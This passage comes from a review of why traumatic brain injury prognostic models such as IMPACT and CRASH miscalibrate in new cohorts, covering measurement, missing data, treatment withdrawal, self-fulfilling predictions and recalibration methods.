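If sedation made patients' motor impairment look more severe than it was, the IMPACT models would be too pessimistic, as they were about deaths. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models also use the motor score to predict unfavourable outcome, and those predictions were close to correct in both cohorts. A less accurate motor score should also lower the calibration slope, but the slopes for death were well above 1. Either sedation had only a modest effect on the predictions, or other changes hid its effect.

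### Scoring disability

Differences in how researchers score disability could also affect how accurate a model appears. Death is hard to misrecord, but the line between severe and moderate disability (GOSE 4 and 5) depends on the interviewer's judgement and the question asked. TRACK-TBI's trained interviewers scored each patient twice, first for all injuries and then for the brain injury alone. A person who cannot shop or travel because of a broken pelvis may count as severely disabled on the first score but not on the second.

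Whether assessors count disability from injuries outside the head matters more now because more patients have serious injuries of this kind. In the CRASH trial, 22% of patients had a major injury outside the head, compared with 49% of the CENTER-TBI patients who met the CRASH entry criteria. The IMPACT models do not include such injuries as predictors. If assessors count the disability these injuries cause, they will record more unfavourable outcomes than the brain injuries alone would produce, but the number of deaths will not change.

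The IMPACT forecasts of disability could then be right on average only because exaggerated motor severity raises the predictions while disability from other injuries raises the observed rate. Dijkland and colleagues' explanation, that more patients now survive with disabilities, fits the figures equally well. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing the model's calibration on the two versions of the GOSE that TRACK-TBI recorded.

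### Missing values and missing patients

Nelson and colleagues point out that data may be missing from a medical record because staff didn't write down normal signs in a patient with a slight injury, or because they couldn't test a patient who was sedated and on a ventilator. Discarding incomplete records would therefore exclude patients with both mild and severe injuries. For many such cases, Retel Helmrich and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, in which the analyst estimates each missing value several times from the patient's other data and combines the results.

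Imputation makes a validation slightly unrealistic, however. Dijkland and colleagues and Yue and colleagues both used patients' outcomes to help fill in missing predictors. This is standard practice and avoids diluting the predictors' effects, but a doctor doesn't know the outcome yet and has to leave a missing value blank or guess it. In CENTER-TBI, only 5% of the predictor values needed for the IMPACT models were missing, so the effect must be small. In TRACK-TBI, 10% of the patients who met the IMPACT criteria had no pupil result and 8% had no Marshall class.

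Missing outcomes are a bigger concern. Both teams used GOSE scores from other dates to estimate the score at six months, and left out patients who had no score at all. Gravesteijn and colleagues' figures for CENTER-TBI allow a rough check of how leaving patients out affects the results. They list an outcome for 1,200 of 1,375 patients, and 348 of those 1,200 (29%) died. Hospitals usually know who died in their care, so most of the other 175 probably survived. If all of them lived, the death rate was 25%, and the models overestimated deaths by more than the published results suggest.

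TRACK-TBI excluded people with end-stage cancer and other severe illnesses, people whose other injuries would interfere with follow-up, and people who spoke neither English nor Spanish. Older patients in the study therefore tend to be healthier than typical patients of the same age with the same scores. The model doesn't account for this difference, so its predicted risks are too high.

Consent can have a similar effect if patients die before anyone can agree on their behalf. If a study enrols every survivor but misses a share s of those who die, the calibration intercept of a perfectly accurate model becomes

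intercept = ln(1 − s)

Missing a quarter of the deaths gives an intercept of −0.29. The IMPACT laboratory model had an intercept of −0.79 in TRACK-TBI. For selection alone to produce this, the study would have to have missed 55% of deaths. It recorded 86 deaths and 355 survivors, so it would have missed about 100 deaths, and the true death rate would be around 35%. That is higher than the 30% in CENTER-TBI, where the patients were older. Some American sites also had permission to enrol patients who could not consent, which should have reduced the number of deaths missed. Selection of this kind could therefore explain part of the error, but probably not all of it.

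### Blood tests and units

Laboratory values depend on the device used to measure them, although they look more objective than a coma score. TRACK-TBI measured the blood protein GFAP on two different Abbott machines and converted the results to a common scale. CENTER-TBI used a test from another company. Retel Helmrich and colleagues advise researchers to report how they collected, stored and analysed samples, and to allow for the time since the injury.

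If a model uses the logarithm of a blood marker with a weight w, and a new hospital's test reads twice as high, every patient's predicted log-odds rise by w × ln 2. The ranking of patients stays the same. The error affects only the calibration intercept, where it looks just like a difference in survival. If only some of the hospitals in a study use the new test, the model also ranks patients less accurately.

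Units can cause the same problem, and probably did in CENTER-TBI. Dijkland and colleagues report a median haemoglobin of 13.0 g/dL for their CENTER-TBI patients. For a largely overlapping group, Gravesteijn and colleagues report a mean of 7.96 g/dL, compared with 12.46 g/dL for the older IMPACT-II patients. An average of 8 g/dL would mean that the typical patient was severely anaemic. The 7.96 figure is probably in millimoles per litre, which European laboratories often use, because 7.96 mmol/L is about 12.8 g/dL, very close to Dijkland and colleagues' median.

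The most likely explanation is that the second paper's table labels values in mmol/L as g/dL. *Deeper IMPACT*, Shubhayu Bhattacharyay's public code repository for another CENTER-TBI analysis, supports this because its instructions include a step to "fix unit mismatches" in haemoglobin. The spread of the values fits this explanation less well. Converted to g/dL, Gravesteijn and colleagues' standard deviation would be 3.8, whereas the middle half of Dijkland and colleagues' patients had values between 11.3 and 14.2, which suggests a standard deviation of a little over 2. The column may have contained mixed units or some stray values.

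All this is an inference from summary figures, and a wrong label in a table does not show that wrong values went into the models. If they did, most patients would have seemed anaemic and the models would have overestimated their risk. The finding that IMPACT predicts too many deaths does not depend on this inference, because Dijkland and colleagues also found that the core and extended models, which do not use haemoglobin, predicted too many.

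## How treatment and monitoring habits change what the data mean

A patient's outcome depends on the injury and on what doctors do about it. The IMPACT and CRASH models use only facts from the first hours, so their predicted risks include the effects of whatever treatment was usual in the development cohort. For patients with the same admission record,

risk = (share treated × risk with treatment) + (share untreated × risk without treatment)

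Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain record die if surgeons operate early and 50% die if they don't. A hospital that operates early on 80% of these patients will lose 34% of them, and one that operates early on 30% will lose 44%. A model fitted at the first hospital would predict too few deaths at the second. This concept shift is due entirely to the difference in care, since the patients and their records are identical.

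Treatment also changes the measurements. A pressure of 12 mmHg inside the skull is reassuring in a patient who needs little treatment, but less so in one who needs a deep drug-induced coma to keep it that low.

### Severe injuries in Australia, the UK and continental Europe

Wiegers and colleagues compared patients with severe injuries in the Australian state of Victoria, the UK and six countries of continental Europe. The patients had similar coma scores and pupil reactions, but their treatment differed. The researchers used the extended IMPACT model to calculate expected outcomes.

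| | Victoria | UK | Continental Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 107 | 171 | 596 |
| Median age | 32 | 44 | 44 |
| Pressure probe in the skull | 75% | 74% | 58% |
| Brain or skull surgery | 68% | 50% | 42% |
| Median time to a decision to withdraw treatment | 3.7 days | 8.0 days | 1.1 days |
| Deaths, observed/expected | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Confidence interval, deaths | 0.49 to 1.23 | 0.51 to 1.15 | 0.60 to 0.87 |
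| Unfavourable outcomes, observed/expected | 1.32 | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| Confidence interval, unfavourable outcomes | 0.96 to 1.68 | 0.84 to 1.42 | 0.85 to 1.09 |
| Survivors with severe disability or in a vegetative state | 51% | 50% | 37% |

IMPACT predicted too many deaths in all three regions, as it did in the whole CENTER-TBI cohort and in TRACK-TBI. Only differences between the regions could therefore be evidence about care, and only if the model's error were the same in each.

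Age differences are unlikely to explain why Victoria had a higher ratio of observed to predicted deaths than Europe. In TRACK-TBI, an IMPACT model greatly overestimated deaths among adults under 65, with no clear sign of this among the few older patients. Victoria's patients were younger than Europe's because Victoria sends many people aged 65 and over with isolated injuries from low falls to hospitals outside the study. This should have made its ratio lower than Europe's, even with identical care. However, the interval is far too wide to show that Victoria's care was worse.

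The ratio for death also depends on how readily doctors withdraw life support. The paper gives withdrawal as the main cause of about 90% of the deaths in Victoria and the UK. The ratio for unfavourable outcome depends less on this, because death and survival with severe disability both count as unfavourable. By this measure Victoria looks worst and continental Europe best, though the differences could again be due to chance. The abstract describes these results both as in line with expectations and as worse than expected. The first description is safer because all three intervals include 1.

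Wiegers and colleagues note that the model accounts for only about a third of the variation in outcome, so unrecorded differences between patients could hide differences in care or be mistaken for them. An unusual ratio is a reason to examine a hospital's patients and records, but it is not a measure of the hospital's quality of care.

### How much of treatment the records explain

A model of how doctors respond to particular signs could work in other hospitals if doctors everywhere responded to those signs in the same way. In *TILTomorrow today*, Bhattacharyay, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2025) tested how well patients' records predict changes in treatment for raised pressure inside the skull. They studied 844 CENTER-TBI patients with pressure probes in 51 intensive-care units, and graded each day's treatment on five levels from none to extreme. The extreme level includes removing part of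 the skull and sedating patients heavily enough to suppress brain activity. A neural network, similar to the team's earlier one for outcome, predicted the next day's level.

| Variables used | Variation in next-day changes explained on day 1 | On later days of the first week |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,008 | 68% | Up to 51% |
| All except treatments and doctors' impressions | 60% | Up to 35% |
| Only those fixed at admission | 54% | 28%, falling to 13% |

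After the first day, about half of the variation remained unexplained. Bhattacharyay and colleagues attribute it to unmeasured factors or to clinicians' personal preferences, but their data can't separate the two. The explained half may also reflect local habits, because the network's training and test patients came from the same units.

In an earlier analysis of 52 CENTER-TBI units, injury severity, scan results and pressure inside the skull explained only 8.9% of the variation in the use of high-intensity treatment. Treatment differed substantially between units, without corresponding differences in patients' outcomes at six months. This is reassuring for models that use only admission data, because treatment choices that barely affect recovery can't change patients' risks much.

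The problem is harder for models that use intracranial pressures or treatments as inputs. In 167 of the 844 patients, the treatment level did not change during the first week. The median level was extreme in this group and mild in the other patients. Median first-day pressure was 12 mmHg in the first group and 10 mmHg in the second, both well below the usual limit of about 20 mmHg. Yet 35% of the first group and 13% of the second had raised pressure that resisted treatment. A model given only the first day's pressures would have missed most of that difference.

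### How often doctors withdraw life support

Withdrawal of life support affects recorded outcomes more directly than any other decision. *Occurrence and timing of withdrawal of life-sustaining measures in traumatic brain injury* (van Veen, van der Jagt and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,022 CENTER-TBI patients in intensive care. Of the 267 who died there, 229 (86%) died after doctors withdrew measures such as ventilation or drugs to support blood pressure.

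The share was 96% in Northern Europe, 91% in Western Europe, 86% in the UK, 85% in Southern Europe and zero in Eastern Europe, though the Eastern European figure is based on only 11 deaths. Hospitals gave lower estimates. In *End-of-life practices in traumatic brain injury patients* (2020), a survey of 67 CENTER-TBI hospitals, 60% of hospitals put the share at half or less. The survey asked about all deaths with severe neurological damage and gave small hospitals the same weight as large ones, which may explain part of the gap.

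Half of the treatment withdrawals came within 72 hours of injury, although the Neurocritical Care Society recommends first observing patients with devastating injuries for up to 72 hours. Some of the patients whose treatment was withdrawn early may already have been brain dead, in which case waiting would have served no purpose. Patients with unreactive pupils were much more likely to have treatment withdrawn early.

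Van Veen and colleagues found no difference in timing between regions after adjusting for patients' injuries, whereas Wiegers and colleagues found much later decisions in the UK. The raw CENTER-TBI figures also suggest later decisions in the UK, where 34% of withdrawals came early, compared with 54% in Western Europe. With only 32 UK withdrawals, the adjusted analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

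Doctors probably did not base these decisions on the IMPACT models. Only 9% of the patients who died after withdrawal had a predicted risk of death of 80% or more under the core model, while 46% had a predicted risk of unfavourable outcome that high. Van Veen and colleagues suggest that doctors were acting more on expected disability than on expected death. If so, a model that predicts death is partly predicting judgements about which disabilities make life not worth living, and these can differ between hospitals, families and decades.

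In Britain, practice has changed while the same generation of prognostic models has been in use. *Hospital mortality, withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy decisions and early secondary brain insults* (Chapalain, Huet and colleagues, 2025) covers 45,684 patients with TBI in 235 intensive-care units in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Between 2009–2010 and 2023–2024, the share of patients whose doctors decided to withdraw life-sustaining treatment rose from 7.5% to 19.7%, and hospital mortality rose from 25.6% to 35.0%. Both trends remained after adjustment for age, pupils, motor score and other predictors. Patients with sepsis or other kinds of trauma showed no similar trends.

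A withdrawal decision preceded 30.7% of the deaths at the start of the period and 57.8% at the end. Deaths without such a decision therefore fell from about 18% of all patients to about 15%, while deaths after one rose from 8% to 20%. Withdrawal need not explain the whole increase in mortality, because some patients who died after a withdrawal decision would have died anyway, and units may have admitted patients who were sicker in unrecorded ways.

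Still, a model fitted to these units in 2009 would predict too few deaths today, whereas IMPACT predicted too many in CENTER-TBI and TRACK-TBI. Chapalain and colleagues also cite a Finnish study in which one-year mortality fell by 10 percentage points between 2003 and 2013, so a single correction for "modern care" would not suit both countries.

### What the patients might have recovered

Nobody can observe how patients who died after treatment was withdrawn would have done if it had continued. Sanders (2024), *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, estimated this by matching patients. It calculated the probability of withdrawal for each of 90 TRACK-TBI patients who died after withdrawal, using age, injuries and other recorded facts, then paired 80 of them with patients who had a similar probability but whose treatment continued.

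Of the 56 matched patients followed to six months, 31 died even with continued treatment. More than 30% of the survivors reached a GOSE of 4 or higher, or at least eight people (one in seven of the 56). Outcomes were worst for the patients with the highest probability of withdrawal, none of whom had reached GOSE 4 at six months, though some had by a year.

These estimates may be too optimistic, because doctors and families see things that a dataset doesn't record and may have continued treatment for the patients who looked more promising. Most prognostic models also count a GOSE of 4 as unfavourable, so a patient could recover by the definition used here and still have the bad outcome that a model predicted.

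A later study followed more than 500 patients with severe injuries for two years. It estimated that over a third could regain partial independence if care continued, as reported in NR Times' *Early care withdrawal may limit recovery after severe TBI, study suggests* (2026). This is not fully separate evidence, because the patients were enrolled through TRACK-TBI, according to UPMC (2026), the medical centre that ran the study.

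Researchers who build a prognostic model have to decide what outcome to record for patients who die after life-sustaining treatment is withdrawn, and most record death. In *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Healy, Edlow and Bodien (2025) compared three methods of estimating the chance of reaching GOSE 4 or higher with continued treatment, using 10,000 simulated cohorts in which the true chance was 27.5%.

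| How doctors choose whose treatment to withdraw | Count as poor outcomes | Leave out | Reweight the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20.7% | 27.5% | 27.6% |
| Only patients who would do badly anyway | 27.5% | 36.9% | 34.8% |
| By six recorded traits | 24.8% | 33.0% | 27.6% |
| By recorded and unrecorded traits | 25.4% | 34.1% | 28.2% |

Reweighting gives more influence to patients whose treatment continued even though withdrawal was likely. A patient who had a 75% chance of withdrawal but continued treatment counts four times, once for themselves and three times for similar patients whose treatment stopped. Counting every withdrawal as a poor outcome is right only if all those patients would have done badly anyway. Healy and colleagues consider the last row the closest to current practice, and no method is exact in that row.

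How a model should handle deaths after withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment also depends on its purpose. An auditor needs to know how many patients die under current practice, including after withdrawal. A family deciding whether to continue treatment needs to know the risk of death if it continues, which a model fitted to all recorded deaths will usually overstate.

### Forecasts that bring about the predicted death

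A prediction of a poor outcome can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the resulting death then appears to confirm the prediction. The Harvard Gazette (2024), reporting on the TRACK-TBI analysis, describes a cycle in which withdrawals worsen the recorded outcomes and so encourage further withdrawals. Doctors' own experience can drive this cycle without a prognostic model, but a model can strengthen it.

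In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove that a model can be both self-fulfilling and harmful. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than before. In their example, a model correctly predicts that cancer patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so a hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. Fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so these patients now die even sooner, and the model separates them from patients with slower-growing tumours better than before.

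The same can happen with calibration. Suppose 100 brain-injured patients have reacting pupils and another 100 do not. With continued treatment, 20 of the first group and 60 of the second would die. A model correctly predicts a 20% risk of death for the first group but wrongly predicts 90% for the second. Doctors who trust the model withdraw life support from 75 patients in the second group. Those 75 die, as do 15 of the other 25 (60%), so the second group has 90 deaths, which matches the model's prediction.

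| | Predicted deaths | Deaths if treatment continues | Deaths once doctors use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils react (100 patients) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pupils do not react (100 patients) | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Observed/predicted deaths | | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| AUC | | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Using the model has caused 30 extra deaths. A later validation study would find perfect calibration and a much higher AUC than before. A hospital that never withdrew treatment would find that the same model predicted far too many deaths, and might wrongly conclude that the model didn't suit its patients.

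Testing the model before doctors used it would have exposed the error in this example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show why, at least in a simple setting with one yes-or-no predictor and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. In that setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction can't have changed anyone's outcome. So if a harmful model looks calibrated in use, either it was miscalibrated beforehand or someone refitted it to the altered outcomes.

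Conversely, a fall in accuracy can be a sign of success, if the model has prompted doctors to give high-risk patients an effective treatment.

It is unclear how much self-fulfilling predictions affect the published tests of IMPACT. The models overestimated deaths less for patients with the highest predicted risk of death. Withdrawing treatment from the patients who looked worst would produce this pattern, but so would larger gains in survival among patients with milder injuries.

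### When and how often staff take measurements

Staff repeat a blood test more often when a patient worries them, so the number of tests can predict death even if every result is normal. If another hospital repeats the test every six hours for everyone, the number no longer reflects staff concern and loses this predictive value. The studies that examine this most directly cover general intensive-care patients, not TBI cohorts.

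Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, separated what staff measured from when they measured it. Three models predicted death in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The simplest used mainly the latest values of measurements such as heart rate. The second added trajectories, which describe how the values had changed and how severe and variable they had been. The third added the timing and frequency of the measurements, called the observation pattern. All three were trained on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital that supplied the data for the MIMIC databases.

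| Information used | AUC, 21,682 later patients in Boston | AUC, 43,878 eICU patients in 204 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Latest values, trajectories | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Latest values, trajectories, observation pattern | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trajectories improved the forecasts by at least as much in the new hospitals as in Boston. Adding the observation pattern improved the forecasts in Boston but not elsewhere, and made them slightly worse when Pike gave every eICU hospital equal weight.

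Models trained on eICU patients did benefit from the patterns, both in eICU hospitals left out of the training and when Pike applied the models to Boston. This held even with only 7,762 training patients, whereas adding the later Boston patients to the original training set brought no clear benefit in eICU. Variety among hospitals seems to matter more than the number of patients, although the two databases also differ in other ways.

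Including observation patterns also made the models more sensitive to missing recent measurements. Pike deleted the last 12 hours of measurements and compared the effect with deleting the same number at random. Log loss, which penalises confident errors and is better when lower, rose by 0.007 for the model with trajectories and by 0.032 for the one with observation patterns. Predictions could worsen similarly in a hospital where staff enter results late.

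The study has a large gap for brain injury. Pike left out the Glasgow Coma Scale because the databases coded it differently, including when staff could not test a response. The analysis also excluded anyone who died or left intensive care within 48 hours, when many withdrawals of life-sustaining treatment after TBI happen.

Modelling observation patterns can sometimes help a model transfer, however. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained a network to jointly predict death, the time of the next blood test and which tests staff would order. They fitted it to patients admitted to the Boston hospital on weekdays and tested it on weekend admissions, when staff order tests differently. It transferred better than models that ignored the ordering of tests. This does not contradict Pike's result, because moving from weekdays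 to weekends in the same hospital is a much smaller change than moving to a different hospital.

A far larger training set does not remove the problem. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name on 127,332 intensive-care patients from one health system, Mass General Brigham. The model learns to continue a patient's record, much as a language model continues a text, and estimates a risk by generating 50 possible continuations and counting how many contain the event. Across 17 tasks, such as predicting death or low blood pressure, its average AUC was 0.830 on new patients from the same system, 0.737 in MIMIC-IV and 0.763 in eICU.

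A conventional model trained separately for each task also fell, from 0.829 to 0.741 and 0.734, so the drop is not specific to TWICE. Lyu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to differences between the databases. For example, the translated records lacked imaging orders, procedures and diagnoses. MIMIC-IV comes from another hospital in Boston, so distance was not the main obstacle.

The team also added treatments to patients' records to see how the forecasts changed. TWICE reproduced the known side effects of drugs, and adding an inert drug barely changed its forecasts. But the opposite treatment moved the forecast in the same direction as the right one for the values that the treatment is meant to correct. Doctors start drugs that raise blood pressure when it is low and not recovering, so a model can learn to associate the drug order with illness. The CENTER-TBI outcome network probably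 learned a similarly misleading association from the drugs against blood clots. If another hospital starts the blood-pressure drugs earlier, the same entry in the record will indicate a different risk.

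## Adapting a model to a new hospital or country

A hospital that finds errors in a model's predicted risks can correct the model using its own patients' outcomes. Changing more of the model requires data from more patients. Developers can reduce the need for local corrections by training a model on data from many hospitals, or by giving more weight to patients who are typical of a broader population. Researchers have recalibrated or refitted the IMPACT and CRASH models in the UK and Austria, but there seems to be little evidence that the corrected models worked on new patients.

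### Four levels of correction

Let L be the log-odds that the original model predicts for a patient. The options below are ordered by how much local data they need, from least to most.

| What the hospital estimates | New log-odds | What this can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | a + L | Risks that are too high or too low overall |
| Intercept and slope | a + bL | Also risks that are too extreme or not spread out enough |
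| Intercept, slope and some predictors | a + bL + d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … | Also predictors whose effect has changed |
| The whole model | a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … | Every weight, without using the old ones |

The first two options use the same line that measures calibration, but the hospital builds a and b into the model. The hospital has to estimate both together, because an intercept calculated with the slope fixed at 1 is usually wrong for any other slope.

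In the third option, d corrects the old weight of one predictor, x. For example, the CRASH CT model adds 1.02 (the logarithm of the odds ratio, 2.77) to the log-odds of early death if the brain has shifted across the midline. Midline shift had no significant effect in CENTER-TBI or TRACK-TBI. With b at 1, a d of −1.02 would cancel the weight the model gives it. Yue and colleagues report that only 100 of the 784 TRACK-TBI patients with scan data had a midline shift, so lowering the intercept instead would also lower the predicted risks of the other 684.

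### A worked example

The IMPACT laboratory model overestimated deaths in TRACK-TBI, with an intercept of −0.79 when the slope is held at 1. To correct a predicted risk of 40%, convert it to log-odds, add the intercept and convert back:

ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41

−0.41 − 0.79 = −1.20

risk = 1 / (1 + e^1.20) = 0.23

The predicted risk falls from 40% to about 23%, with a range of 19% to 28% across the confidence interval for the intercept (−1.05 to −0.53). The same correction lowers a predicted risk of 10% to 5% and one of 80% to 64%.

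Adjusting a model's intercept shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount, and adjusting its slope multiplies them by a positive number. Neither correction changes the order of patients or the AUC, so neither can restore a model's lost ability to rank patients. In *Early prediction of incident delirium in traumatic brain injury*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the records of one Boston hospital to build a model of delirium in intensive care. Its AUC was 0.82 there and 0.71 in the eICU database. Recalibrating it for the eICU patients could correct the predicted risks but not raise the AUC.

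A single intercept also cannot correct errors that differ between groups. Yue and colleagues report separate intercepts by age and severity, which show the errors that would remain after this correction.

| TRACK-TBI patients | Intercept before | Intercept after adding −0.79 to everyone | True risk if the model first gave 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.79 | 0 | 23% |
| GCS 3–8 | −0.71 | 0.08 | 25% |
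| GCS 9–12 | −1.29 | −0.50 | 16% |
| Age 17–64 | −1.00 | −0.21 | 20% |
| Age 65 and over | 0.28 | 1.07 | 47% |

The last column assumes that each intercept is exact and applies equally to everyone in the group. On these figures, the correction improves the forecasts for younger adults and makes those for older patients much worse. It would lower a 70-year-old's predicted risk from 40% to 23%, when the true risk was 47%. The older group was very small, so the size of this error is uncertain. But a hospital that treats many older patients should check the model's predictions for them separately before applying an average correction. If it had enough data to give each age group its own intercept, the ranking of patients by predicted risk would change and the AUC could improve.

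### Small samples

Yue and colleagues estimated their intercept from 441 patients, with a margin of error of ±0.26. For a hospital with 100 similar patients, the margin would be about ±0.55, and a predicted risk of 40% could be corrected to anywhere from 15% to 34%. The slope, estimated at 1.37 in TRACK-TBI, would have an interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.0, so the hospital could not tell whether the original predictions were too extreme or not spread out enough.

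A hospital therefore has to choose between two kinds of error. If it keeps the old intercept, it keeps whatever bias that intercept has. If it estimates a new one, it removes the bias but adds chance error from its own small sample. The expected squared error is

bias² + variance

For patients like those in TRACK-TBI, the variance of the estimated intercept is about 7.8/n, where n is the number of local patients. If the old intercept is wrong by 0.79, a new estimate is better on average once n exceeds about 13. If it is wrong by only 0.2, the hospital needs about 195 patients. Both figures are rough, especially the first, because 13 patients might include only two or three deaths. Each extra weight the hospital re-estimates adds variance, so refitting a whole model on a few hundred patients often produces predictions that are too extreme.

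There is a compromise between keeping the old weights and replacing them. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, choose the weights that minimise

prediction error on local patients + α × sum of (new weight − old weight)²

A large α keeps the new weights close to the old ones, while the old weights have no effect if α is zero. The team chose α by cross-validation on the local patients. For models made of decision trees, they kept each tree's splitting rules and moved only its numerical outputs towards the local data.

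They tested this on 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases, predicting kidney failure, circulatory failure and two related blood values. The unchanged outside model did best when there were very few local patients, the adjusted outside model did best when there were more, and a purely local model did best when there were a great many. For five of the six main databases, the outside data helped as much as records from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. The outside data stopped improving predictions once roughly 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For predicting the blood values at a Chinese children's hospital, the outside data, which came almost entirely from adults, helped only as much as records from about 100 local patients.

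These thresholds come from models that make many short-term forecasts per patient, so they don't apply directly to a single forecast of death at six months. But few hospitals will ever have thousands of brain-injured patients with known outcomes, so most would do better to adjust an existing model than to build their own.

A hospital with plenty of records can have a model trained on its own data. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* reports that three Dutch hospitals use a model that predicts readmission to intensive care, which its developers trained separately on each hospital's data. The paper calls this approach slow and costly, and says it is difficult for hospitals with little data.

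### Before and after recalibration

The largest recalibration in TBI comes from the UK. *External Validation and Recalibration of Risk Prediction Models* (Harrison, Griggs and colleagues, 2015) tested ten models, including IMPACT and CRASH, on 2,975 patients from 67 critical care units. The IMPACT laboratory model ranked patients best, with an AUC of 0.78 for death and 0.71 for unfavourable outcome. Its predicted risks of death were accurate, but it predicted far too few unfavourable outcomes.

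After recalibration, all ten models had excellent calibration and ranked patients slightly better. A new intercept and slope cannot improve ranking, so the team must also have changed some of the weights. The team recommended the recalibrated models for future British research but judged them too inaccurate to guide decisions about individual patients.

The model's errors in these British units were almost the reverse of those in TRACK-TBI, where it overestimated deaths but was about right for unfavourable outcome. A British unit that applied the American correction of −0.79 would have made its accurate predictions of death less accurate.

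A local correction also depends on the quality of the follow-up. The study obtained six-month outcomes for 81% of patients. *Risk Adjustment In Neurocritical care (RAIN)* (Harrison, Prabhu and colleagues, 2013) reports that 61% of patients with a known outcome had an unfavourable one. The 2015 paper gives a rate of 57.4% after estimating the missing outcomes. A local intercept would differ by about 0.15 depending on which figure was used.

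In Austria, Majdan and colleagues found that the original Nijmegen model performed best, but that the IMPACT extended and CRASH basic models did about as well once refitted. The choice of published model may therefore matter less if a hospital has enough data to refit it.

When researchers correct a model and check its calibration in the same patients, good calibration is largely automatic, so it is weak evidence that the correction works. Li and colleagues appear to have used the same 317 eICU patients to correct and check their delirium model. A hospital could get a fairer test by estimating the correction on one year's patients and checking it on the next year's.

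Gravesteijn and colleagues refitted models on thousands of patients treated up to 2004, then tested them on later patients in CENTER-TBI. The models still overestimated deaths. Refitting did not prevent this because it used no patients from the new cohort.

Results from outside TBI are mixed. The British ICNARC model predicts death among critical care patients of all kinds, and its developers regularly recalibrate it on national data. *External validation of the intensive care national audit & research centre (ICNARC)* applied the 2009 version to 23,269 patients treated in Scotland between 2007 and 2009. The calibration intercept was −0.02 and the slope 1.02, close to the ideal values of 0 and 1, and performance was stable across the three years. This is evidence that a recalibrated model can work in a neighbouring country, but the study period was too short to show whether it stays accurate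 for long.

Recalibration was less successful for models of child mortality in Kenyan hospitals. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* used data collected from 20 county hospitals between 2014 and 2021. Calibration may have improved, but it still fell short of the ideal. The records also lacked one predictor, unconsciousness, so the researchers substituted a simpler scale of alertness. Recalibration cannot recover the information missing after such a substitution, although it can adjust for the substitution on average.

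### Training on many hospitals

A developer can try to prevent some of these errors by using data from several hospitals from the start, because a pattern found in all of them is more likely to hold in the next one. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, tested this on 334,812 intensive-care stays from one Dutch, one Swiss and two American databases, training neural networks to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis.

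Networks trained on one database lost as much as 0.21 in AUC when applied to another. Training on three databases reduced the loss on the fourth. For predicting death, these pooled models had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for models trained and tested on the same database. The pooled models often did about as well as the best model from any single database, which is useful because a new hospital can't know in advance which database would suit it best.

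The pooled models still often overestimated risk. Death rates in intensive care ranged from 5.5% to 15.8% across the four databases, and training on a mixture of hospitals does not show what the rate will be at a new one. A hospital that adopts a pooled model may therefore need to correct the intercept.

A model can also keep its AUC on new data and still perform worse than a model trained on those data. A sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUC of 0.75 there and 0.77 in MIMIC-IV, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.82 on that database. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend training such a local model for comparison whenever the new data are large enough.

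They also tried five training methods designed to favour patterns shared by all the hospitals. None was consistently better than simply pooling the data. One raised the AUC for kidney injury in the Swiss database from 0.68 to 0.75, but lowered it in the other three.

Londschien and colleagues had more success with a method that penalises a model if its predictions are too high or too low on average in any one database. The method reduced the squared error for one of the blood values by about 1% in several new databases and by about 3% in the Chinese children's hospital. The size of the penalty is hard to choose without data from the new hospital. Penalties chosen by cross-validation on the training databases tended to be too small for the most unusual hospitals.

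Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) were more optimistic in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*. They found that one model trained across many eICU hospitals worked well in others, even compared with a model retrained on the new hospital's own data. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest this is because eICU covers 208 hospitals, so nearly every new one resembles at least one in the training data. But all of them are American, so the result is little evidence of how well a model would work in another country.

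### Choosing and weighting cohorts by similarity

A hospital without enough outcome data to recalibrate could look for a model trained on a similar cohort. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied how much similarity matters, using six cohorts of patients in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They trained models on each cohort to predict whether the cancer would return within five years and tested them on the others.

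Researchers measured how much two cohorts differed by comparing their predictors and outcomes together, and calibration error as the average gap between predicted and observed risk. The correlation between cohort difference and calibration error was 0.61 among patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 among those who also had chemotherapy. The model from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore had a calibration error below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama but nearly 0.35 in Graz. A team that validated it only in Rotterdam and Yokohama could have concluded that it worked everywhere.

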